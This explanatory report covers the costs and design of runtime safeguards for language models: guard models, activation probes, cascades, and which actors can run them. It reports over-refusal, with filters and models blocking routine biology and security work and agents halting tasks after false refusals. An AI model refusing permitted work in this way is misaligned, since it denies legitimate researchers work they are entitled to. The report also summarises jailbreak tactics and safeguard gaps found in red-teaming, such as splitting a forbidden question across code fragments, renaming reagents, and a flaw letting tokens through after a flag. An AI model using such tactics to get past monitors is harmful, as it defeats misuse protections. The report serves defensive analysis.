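# How the cost of runtime safeguards affects whether AI developers adopt them

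## What runtime safeguards are and who can run them

A runtime safeguard is a check that runs while people are using an AI model and can block misuse. It examines what a user sends to the model, what the model produces, or the model's internal activity in between. Developers of the most capable language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text and code on request) now run such checks to prevent the models from helping with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The checks add to a company's computing costs and sometimes annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the computing cost of the checks fell from about a quarter of the cost of serving a model to about 1% between 2025 and 2026. Whether that drop changes anyone's behaviour depends partly on who can run a safeguard.

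### Misuse and the limits of refusal training

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, defines misuse as deliberately using a model to harm public safety or national security. Its examples include developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and generating sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.

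The text of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of scientists making a live vaccine, who have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. For computer security, Anthropic sorts requests to its Fable 5 model into four groups. Ransomware and other malware are prohibited. Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits are high-risk dual use, because security professionals and criminals both do them every day. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, and patching software or analysing logs is benign. A legitimate penetration test differs from a break-in in who does it and who gave permission, and the text of a request can't prove either.

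Developers first address misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. They continue its training on examples in which the right answer is to decline, and they reward it for responses that human raters or another AI system prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, explains in its report on frontier mitigations that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A user may still get an answer to a harmful request through a jailbreak, a workaround such as rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

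The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models refuse jailbreak prompts when they have no other protection around them. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to beat its earlier models. On the high-risk biology set, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts, and GPT-6 Astra, after new training against jailbreaks, refused 97.3%. The 5.8% is low by design because the prompts target older models, but the 97.3% is a real advance. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one prompt in 37. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed about a quarter of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. For the systems of 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

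Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model past its safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need detailed and reliable help with nearly every step. A jailbreak that works on only one question is therefore of little use to them, while a universal jailbreak in effect removes the model's safeguards. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

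Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured what a separate layer of checks adds. In an automated test using jailbreaks held out of the training data, the model alone refused 14% of attempts, while the system with classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs refused over 95%. They had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

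### Guard models and activation probes

Most of these checks are of two types, and the difference between them decides who can use which.

A guard model is a separate language model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. The simplest version is an ordinary language model instructed to label passages as harmful or harmless. Developers get better results at lower cost by training a model for the job. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, or Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs from a written list of rules, which classed explaining the properties of household chemicals as permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden. They had a language model generate thousands of examples of each category, then disguised many of them with translations, paraphrases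 and known jailbreaks. A guard model needs only the text, so it can check the inputs or outputs of any developer's language model.

An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the protected model's activations, the long lists of intermediate values the model computes for each token (a word or a piece of a word) it writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the basic probe as p = σ(W·ψ + b). Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. The probe computes one weighted sum per token, using values the model has already computed. During training, the researchers average the score over a run of neighbouring tokens so that a single unusual value does not cause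 a harmless answer to be flagged.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal state holds. Later work turned them into monitors that often catch problems earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But activations differ between models, so a probe built for one model doesn't work on another, and OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model. Running a probe also requires access to the activations, which in practice means running the model.

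### One request, from arrival to account review

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to improve a method for growing a toxin. The user could be a drug developer or a poisoner. OpenAI's published description of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra lets readers trace the message through those safeguards.

The toxin question first goes to a fast classifier that only determines whether the conversation touches biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. OpenAI runs this classifier on all conversations. A question about a tax return goes no further, while the toxin question goes on to a slower and stronger guard model. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to one that uses more. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage can be set to flag conversations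 readily, because a flag there leads to a closer look rather than a refusal.

Checking the input is not enough, because attackers have hidden a forbidden question in harmless fragments throughout a long piece of computer code, then told the model to assemble and answer it. So the checks continue while the model writes. The model may still refuse because of its refusal training. If it answers, the text streams to the user as the model produces it, and in higher-risk uses activation probes run at the same time. When the probes' scores suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then resumes if the content is harmless.

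The second-stage guard model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks the output. It assigns the response to a category in a list of threats, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk categories. Anthropic's 2025 system had an output classifier that rescored the answer at every token and could stop it mid-sentence. How the system acts on the classifier's scores matters as much as the classifier itself. One tester in the Anthropic trial appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

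An output can also look harmless when seen without the question that prompted it. Attackers had the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", and a classifier that sees only the answer will tend to let that through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with one that assesses the question and answer together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. That ratio is rough because the counts are so small, but a lower rate is consistent with the attacks the team had already seen.

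The system then releases the answer or blocks it. A block can produce an error message or send the request to another model. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's system falls back to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. If the request was harmless, either outcome is a false refusal. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false refusals by setting its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and an update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In an outside test by the biosecurity group SecureBio, catching more dangerous requests came with more false refusals. OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should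 refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

The last step is to review accounts as well as single messages, because an attacker can spread a project over many sessions that each seem acceptable. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The review can lead to stricter blocking, an invitation to apply to a programme for vetted professionals, or a ban. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better than classifiers do, but they are slow and need permission to read what users wrote.

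Apart from refusal training, all of these safeguards operate outside the model. Anthropic (2026), for example, released the same model as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, a version for general use with additional safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Safeguards outside the model are therefore present only if the party running the model, or a party handling its traffic, chooses to add them.

### Five actors and what each can run

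| Actor | Guard model | Activation probe | Account review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer serving a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller developer serving its own model | Yes | Yes, if its serving software supports probes | Yes |
| Company building on another firm's model | Yes, on its own product's traffic | No | Its own customers only |
| Inference provider hosting open-weight models | Yes, one can cover many models | Yes, but each model needs its own | Yes |
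| Person running a model privately | Yes, and can switch it off | Yes, and can switch it off | None |

A large developer with a closed model keeps the model on servers it controls and lets people use it only through its own apps and its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. The developer has the text, the activations and the account records, and staff to retrain the probes whenever a new model comes out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in this position.

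A smaller developer that serves its own model has the same access in principle, but it may lack people, training data and suitable software. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), continuous monitoring is practical only with probes built into the inference engine, the program that runs the model for users. Until recently, the available tools for reading activations were designed for offline research. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free library that runs probes inside vLLM, an open-source inference engine. The operator can run a probe as a step in generation, where it can abort a request before the next token, or alongside generation, where it adds no delay. The operator also has to choose whether to let the text through or stop it when a probe takes too long. A small firm can therefore get the software, but it still needs a probe that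 works on its own model.

Many companies have no model of their own and build products, such as a tutoring service or a coding tool, on a model they reach through a supplier's API. They can run a guard model on the text they send and receive, but they can't use probes, because the activations stay on the supplier's machines. They also get whatever safeguards the supplier runs. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive person without cutting off the whole product. A company that runs a downloaded model on servers it controls can use both guard models and probes.

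The fourth actor, the inference provider, sells access to models that others have made, mostly open-weight ones, and runs them itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Since the provider runs the model, it has access to both the text and the activations. A provider offering fifty models would need fifty probes, but one guard model could screen the traffic for all of them. A website that only distributes the files can set terms of use and act on reports of misuse, but it can't screen traffic because it receives no requests to the model.

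Finally, individuals can download the weights and run them at home or on rented machines. They can install Llama Guard or write a probe, and some have good reason to, for example if their children use the computer. But the person who decides whether to turn the safeguard on is also the person it would restrain, and they can train away the model's own refusals too. Lowering the cost of a safeguard therefore doesn't make it more attractive to someone intent on misuse.

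Cost can therefore matter to the first four actors but hardly matters to a malicious private user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to encourage or enforce the use of safeguards across such different actors as one of several evidence gaps, and also points to a need for research on how well safeguards work for small and medium-sized enterprises. Two questions remain. The first is whether companies that run no safeguards start to do so once the price falls. The second is whether a government that wants more safeguards should require a result or specify the technology. Pollution control is a useful comparison for both questions because the firm also bears the cost there, while most of the harm falls on others.

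## What it costs to run a safeguard

The figures of a quarter and 1% for Anthropic's safeguards cover only computation. A developer also pays people to build a safeguard and review what it flags. The safeguard makes users wait slightly longer and turns away some customers with harmless requests. Some of these costs occur once and others recur with every token, so the same safeguard can be cheap for one firm and unaffordable for another.

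A simple formula gives the cost per token:

c = F/N + g + r × L

F is the fixed cost of building the safeguard and keeping it current over some period, such as a year, and N is the number of tokens the firm serves in that period. The guard's computation costs g per token. False refusals occur r times per token, and each costs the firm L on average. As traffic grows, F/N shrinks, while g and rL stay roughly constant. The formula leaves out delay, which is hard to price. It also leaves out human review, but a firm can include in g whatever part of that cost grows with traffic.

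### Fixed costs

Anthropic's work on the Fable 5 biology classifier in the summer of 2026 shows some of what goes into F. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail. It collected comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still flagged harmful requests. Testing against jailbreaks is a further expense, and much of the work has to be repeated when attackers find a new method or the developer releases a new model.

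The work also takes time, and the delay can cost more than the salaries. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model with its broad biology block instead, in effect accepting a high r for a while in order to launch sooner.

A firm can also lower F by accepting a higher g. In the usual method, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and a classifier learns the boundary from them. The classifier never sees the written policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a free guard model that instead takes a written policy from the operator along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it. A firm can then change its rules by editing a document, but the guard has to process the policy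 and write out its reasoning on each check, which raises g. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and for complex risks the training may be worth paying for.

A safeguard with a fixed cost is more expensive per token for a developer with less traffic. Suppose that one costs $1 million a year to build and maintain. (This figure and any others in this section without a source are illustrative.) A large developer that serves 10 trillion tokens a year would spend $0.10 per million tokens on it. A small one that serves 10 billion, or about 5 million requests of 2,000 tokens each, would spend $100 per million tokens. It would struggle to pass that cost on to its customers, since $100 is twice the price of a million output tokens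 from Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Computation

The computation a guard model adds depends on its size relative to the model it protects. In a dense language model, every parameter is used to process every token, so the work per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A guard with 8 billion parameters therefore adds about 11% to the computation of a dense model with 70 billion parameters, and about 100% to that of a dense model with 8 billion.

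These percentages assume that the guard processes each token once. A guard that checks the question on arrival and then processes it again with the answer does more computation, and a cascade that sends a tenth of traffic to the guard does much less. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the guard and the model should be compared by the parameters each uses per token. A guard with far fewer parameters than such a model has in total can still add substantially to its computation.

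OpenAI has published one figure from live products. In some launches up to October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. If the total includes both serving and checking, the checks added about 19% to the compute needed for serving (16 divided by 84). This is the same order of magnitude as the quarter that Anthropic's classifiers added in 2025, before it redesigned them. The 16% is a peak, though, and OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts as it learns which risks appear in practice. The same reasoning model also checks images and video step by step while other models generate them, so the figure may not apply to text.

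Most firms can't run experiments on that scale, but they can look up the price of renting a guard model. OpenRouter is a marketplace that routes requests to competing hosting companies. In November 2026, its page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed two hosts for OpenAI's smaller guard model. One charged $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, and the other charged $0.075 and $0.30.

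Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs the customer 3.5 cents. If the guard reads those 1,500 tokens and a 1,000-token policy, then writes 200 tokens of reasoning, the check costs about 0.02 cents at the cheaper host, or 0.6% of the price of the answer. If the protected model is instead as small as the guard and sells at the guard's price, the answer costs 0.017 cents, and the check costs about a quarter more than the answer.

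A safeguard's percentage overhead means little without the size and price of the model it protects. Renting a guard model adds little to the costs of a developer whose own model is expensive, but it would more than double the costs of a company that sells access to small models at a few cents per million tokens.

### Delay

A check that must finish before the answer starts makes the user wait. OpenRouter measured delays of 0.36 seconds at the cheaper host of the guard model and 0.17 seconds at the other. Someone who asks a single question will barely notice. An AI agent that calls a model 200 times to finish a task would take 72 seconds longer at the cheaper host if each call had to wait for a check.

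A safeguard adds proportionally less delay when the model it protects is slower. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard for models that take images as well as text. A small classifier scores each request, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests and passes clearly harmless ones. When the score is in between, the system adds examples of harmless exchanges to the prompt to steer the model towards a safe answer. The safeguard raised the average response time from 0.74 to 0.87 seconds (17.6%) on a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 2.86 to 3.13 seconds (9.4%) on one with 30 billion.

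Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the classifier taking nearly the same time in each case, so that it matters less as the model's own work grows. That is probably part of the explanation, but the added delay also rose from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds, perhaps because the larger model has to read the extra examples too. The 9.4% is based on elapsed time rather than computation, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 16%.

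Running the check alongside the answer, as OpenAI does in some circumstances, avoids most of the delay. But the user may see part of a harmful answer before the system stops it.

A firm that rents a guard also depends on the host to keep it running. OpenRouter showed uptime of 99.3% for the slower host and 81.3% for the faster one. During an outage, the firm must either let requests through unchecked or refuse them.

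### False refusals in biology and security work

For people who do legitimate work in sensitive fields, false refusals can be a safeguard's biggest drawback. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested for false refusals with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The benchmark also includes 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. One asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as a toxin only by inspecting the attached sequence file. Each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent attempted every task three times.

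Refusal rates on routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, where the rates ranged from 1% to 62%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" and miss dangers in the data.

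The test was designed to be difficult for the filters. Its routine tasks are full of alarming vocabulary, while its hazardous tasks avoid it, and Wintermute and colleagues say that a perfect system might refuse some of the routine tasks. Several of these researchers also work for LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists and has an interest in models that answer biology questions. The rates don't apply to biology questions in general, and still less to all traffic, but they show that a researcher in virology or toxicology could hardly have relied on some of these products.

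*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) controlled for wording more tightly. It uses 47 sets of three requests for help with protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target changes, for example from a human protein to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium to a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about harmless human proteins, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%. Most of the other models tested refused fewer than 7%.

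Opus 4.6 had refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, less than half the rate of its successor, and both versions refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so the extra refusals added no protection on this test. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of those about the most dangerous targets, so a system can tell the two apart fairly well with much less inconvenience to users. The test doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, which Anthropic may have wanted to improve with the stricter setting. It also predates the August update to the Fable 5 classifier.

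False refusals do more damage as people hand longer tasks to agents, because one refusal can end the whole task. If each step has a 1% chance of a false refusal and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has about an 18% chance of at least one. A person can rephrase a blocked question, but an agent may simply stop. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task after a harmless request set off a safeguard.

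In computer security, the evidence comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, against 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The models date from 2024, and the refusals were their own rather than a filter's, so the results indicate which kinds of work suffer but are a poor guide to current rates.

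One response is to consider who sends each kind of request before deciding whether to block it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating requests on five properties, including how much they help defenders and how often legitimate users make them. In the formula, blocking a request that defenders make every day raises r much more than blocking one they make once a year.

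### What a false refusal costs the provider

Under its billing rules for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic absorbed most of the direct cost of its classifier's mistakes instead of passing it to customers. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) sets out the rules at the model's launch in June. If a classifier blocked a request before the model had written anything, Anthropic charged nothing for the input. Switching models mid-conversation normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the base input price, because the new model has to process the whole conversation. When a blocked request moved to the fallback model, Anthropic charged a tenth of the base price instead.

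By September, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company had started charging customers for early blocks in three categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The company says it measures few false positives in these categories and wants to disrupt people who probe its safeguards at scale. Blocks for cybersecurity remain free, which suggests that false refusals are still more common there. In every category, when a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already written.

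A 100,000-token request to Fable 5.1 costs $1 to process if none of it is already cached. If the cybersecurity classifier mistakenly blocks the request before any output, Anthropic doesn't collect the $1. If the biology classifier does so, the customer pays the $1 and then pays again for the fallback model's answer. Either way, the attempt counts towards the customer's usage limits.

Developers lose more when customers leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. This is one founder's impression, without numbers, but Anthropic evidently considered the complaint serious enough to address when it launched Fable 5.1. It announced that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

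The cost of false refusals depends almost entirely on L, the loss from each one. If 1% of requests are wrongly refused and the average request has 2,000 tokens, there are five false refusals per million tokens. At a loss of one cent each, they cost $0.05 per million tokens, a little less than the price of running the same text through a rented guard model. At a loss of one dollar each, they cost $5, about 70 times the price of the guard model.

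Providers may also undercount the losses, because they decide what counts as a mistake. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic regards this as the classifier working correctly, even though the company loses a customer when a drug developer can't use the model.

### Staff for review and appeals

Besides reviewing flagged accounts, a developer's staff respond to users who think a block was wrong and check the credentials of professionals who ask for wider access. If a customer asks the model to explain its answer and the request still fails after rewording, Anthropic tells them to contact its support staff. It also runs a programme that gives verified life scientists looser biology safeguards.

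The large developers publish little about what human review costs, but a rough calculation suggests that it is modest per token at scale. If one request in 100,000 goes to a reviewer who spends ten minutes on it at $60 an hour, and requests average 2,000 tokens, review costs $10 for every 200 million tokens, or $0.05 per million. A firm with 5 million requests a year would pay $500 to review 50 cases. But it would need a reviewer who can judge whether a question about virus genetics is dangerous, and such a person is hard to hire for a few hours a year.

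### What this implies for small firms

The table collects the illustrative numbers, in dollars per million tokens. It assumes that the guard reads each token once at the cheaper rental price, and that 1% of requests are wrongly refused, costing the firm one cent each. The last column is for a small firm that uses a free guard model and spends $20,000 on staff time to install, adapt and test it.

| Cost | Large developer, own safeguard | Small firm, own safeguard | Small firm, free guard model |
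|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served per year | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Fixed cost per year | $1 million | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Fixed cost per million tokens | $0.10 | $100.00 | $2.00 |
| Guard computation | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| False refusals | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total per million tokens | $0.22 | $100.12 | $2.12 |

At these prices, computation costs the large developer $700,000 a year, about a third of its total, so reducing it can save a substantial amount. The small firm would spend $700 a year on computation. Eliminating this cost would reduce the firm's total by less than 4% if it used the free guard model, and by less than 0.1% if it built its own safeguard. A ready-made guard helps the small firm far more than a faster one, because the guard's developer has already paid for most of the fixed work.

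The table probably understates the small firm's disadvantage, since it gives all three firms the same rate of false refusals. Anthropic cut its rate with weeks of expert work and new training data. A firm that spends $20,000 in total can't do the same for its own users, so it will either block more harmless requests or set its guard to miss more harmful ones. Each lost customer may also matter more to a small firm.

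Among companies outside the largest laboratories, inference providers that host small models have the most to gain from cheaper computation. Some of them serve enough traffic to spread a fixed cost over many requests, but they all sell tokens at low prices, and a guard as large as the model it protects could double their costs.

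## How classifiers became cheap to run

In early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of the model they protected. By January 2026, Anthropic had a replacement that added about 1%. A company that hosts small models at low prices has more to gain from such a saving than Anthropic does, but whether it can achieve one depends on how Anthropic did it.

### The 2025 system

The prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack was too strict and too expensive for real use. Its classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and they were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's three model sizes, between the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus.

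Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They trained its classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a longer list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds, the scores above which the system blocks a message. They estimated its overhead at 23.7% by applying a cost to each input and output token in a random sample of real requests, assuming an efficient implementation.

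Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant when it announced the system. With a broader set of rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

Anthropic opened the chemical-weapons version to public attack for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody obtained detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The company therefore wanted a safeguard that was cheaper to run and harder to beat.

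### Judging the answer together with the question

The first change increased the compute the safeguard needed by about 50%. The older design had a Haiku-sized classifier for inputs and a smaller one for outputs, and attackers exploited the gap between them. The exchange classifier replaced both. It scores the question, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking the question into account each time. It reuses its earlier computation, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch. It still needed more compute than the older design because a Haiku-sized model now had to process the outputs too.

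In return, attackers had to work harder. They found four methods that worked on all eight test questions against the older design, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### Sending on only the suspicious exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier to form a cascade. An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the formula for what such a system costs:

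C = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, C₂ is what the second stage would cost if it ran on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage sends to the second. The study counts only harmless traffic, on the assumption that harmful requests are a negligible share of the total.

In the 2026 cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per input as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, a reduction by a factor of 2.3. The first stage makes up 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the cascade's cost, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

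The reported reduction was larger, a factor of 5.4, because the team also moved to newer models. The second stage was now a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran on more efficient software. These changes cut the cost by a factor of 3 before the cascade saved anything, more than the cascade's own factor of 2.3. Multiplying the two gives 6.9 rather than 5.4, but the inputs are approximate, so the gap could come from rounding.

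The formula also shows that the first stage offered the larger remaining saving. Halving its cost would have cut the total by 38%, while halving the share of traffic sent on, from 10% to 5%, would have cut it by only 12%.

In a cascade, an attack that gets past the cheap first stage never reaches the stronger classifier. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Paid testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None was a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

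### Why a probe costs almost nothing

An activation probe can do the first stage's job for a tiny fraction of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They take it to have 46 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token. The probe's weighted sum takes one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

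A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma needs about 54 billion, so the guard would add about 15% to its computation, while the probe would add about 0.0007%.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether such small classifiers could detect anything useful, using prompts about biological weapons. They compared probes with guard models that cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the protected model. A probe that used a moving average of its token scores performed between the 2% guard and the 9% guard. They also tried retraining only the last layer of a copy of the protected model, which let them reuse the computation from all the earlier layers. That detector slightly outperformed the 25% guard,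 with an estimated overhead of about 4%. The overhead figure is illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models, and therefore the real costs, confidential. The test was also fairly easy, because the attackers who wrote the prompts had been trying to beat other classifiers.

Training a probe to score an unfinished answer takes some care. The training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, halfway between the two labels. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the error at each token t a weight:

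w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score at that token, averaged over 16 tokens, before conversion to a probability. The sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so training doesn't penalise the probe for treating the shared paragraph as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which makes sense when one flag is enough to stop an answer.

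On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier previously used as the cascade's first stage, and almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores caught more attacks than either did alone.

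### The final system and its real savings

In the system that Anthropic built from these parts, a probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier made from Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. With C₁ close to zero, the formula gives a cost of 0.055, which is lower than the earlier cascade's 0.433 by a factor of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of roughly 8.

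The table gives their results for all four designs, with refusal rates converted to refusals per million requests.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals per million requests | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 730 | 13 in 695,000 test queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
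| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5% figure is the final system's cost relative to the older safeguard, not its overhead on the model. If the older safeguard added 23.7% to the cost of serving the model, the new one adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. This agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports an overhead of roughly 1%.

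The paper also describes a 40-fold reduction, which is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs (150/3.5 is about 43). Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The 43-fold reduction is the product of a factor of 3 from newer models and software, 1.8 from the first cascade and 7.9 from the probe.

Even the 1% figure depends on which model the safeguard protects. Anthropic calculated it for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, but measured the system's refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is in a smaller model class. If Sonnet 4.5 needed a fifth as much computation per token as Opus 4.0 (an illustrative figure), the same classifier would add about 5%.

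The improvement in refusals is less certain than the saving in computation. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from those 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the team's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop was about 32%, and the final system refused more than either of the two designs before it. Still, 0.05% is a twentieth of the 1% rate assumed in the earlier cost table. Because it is an average over all traffic, it is a poor guide to how often a toxicologist would be refused.

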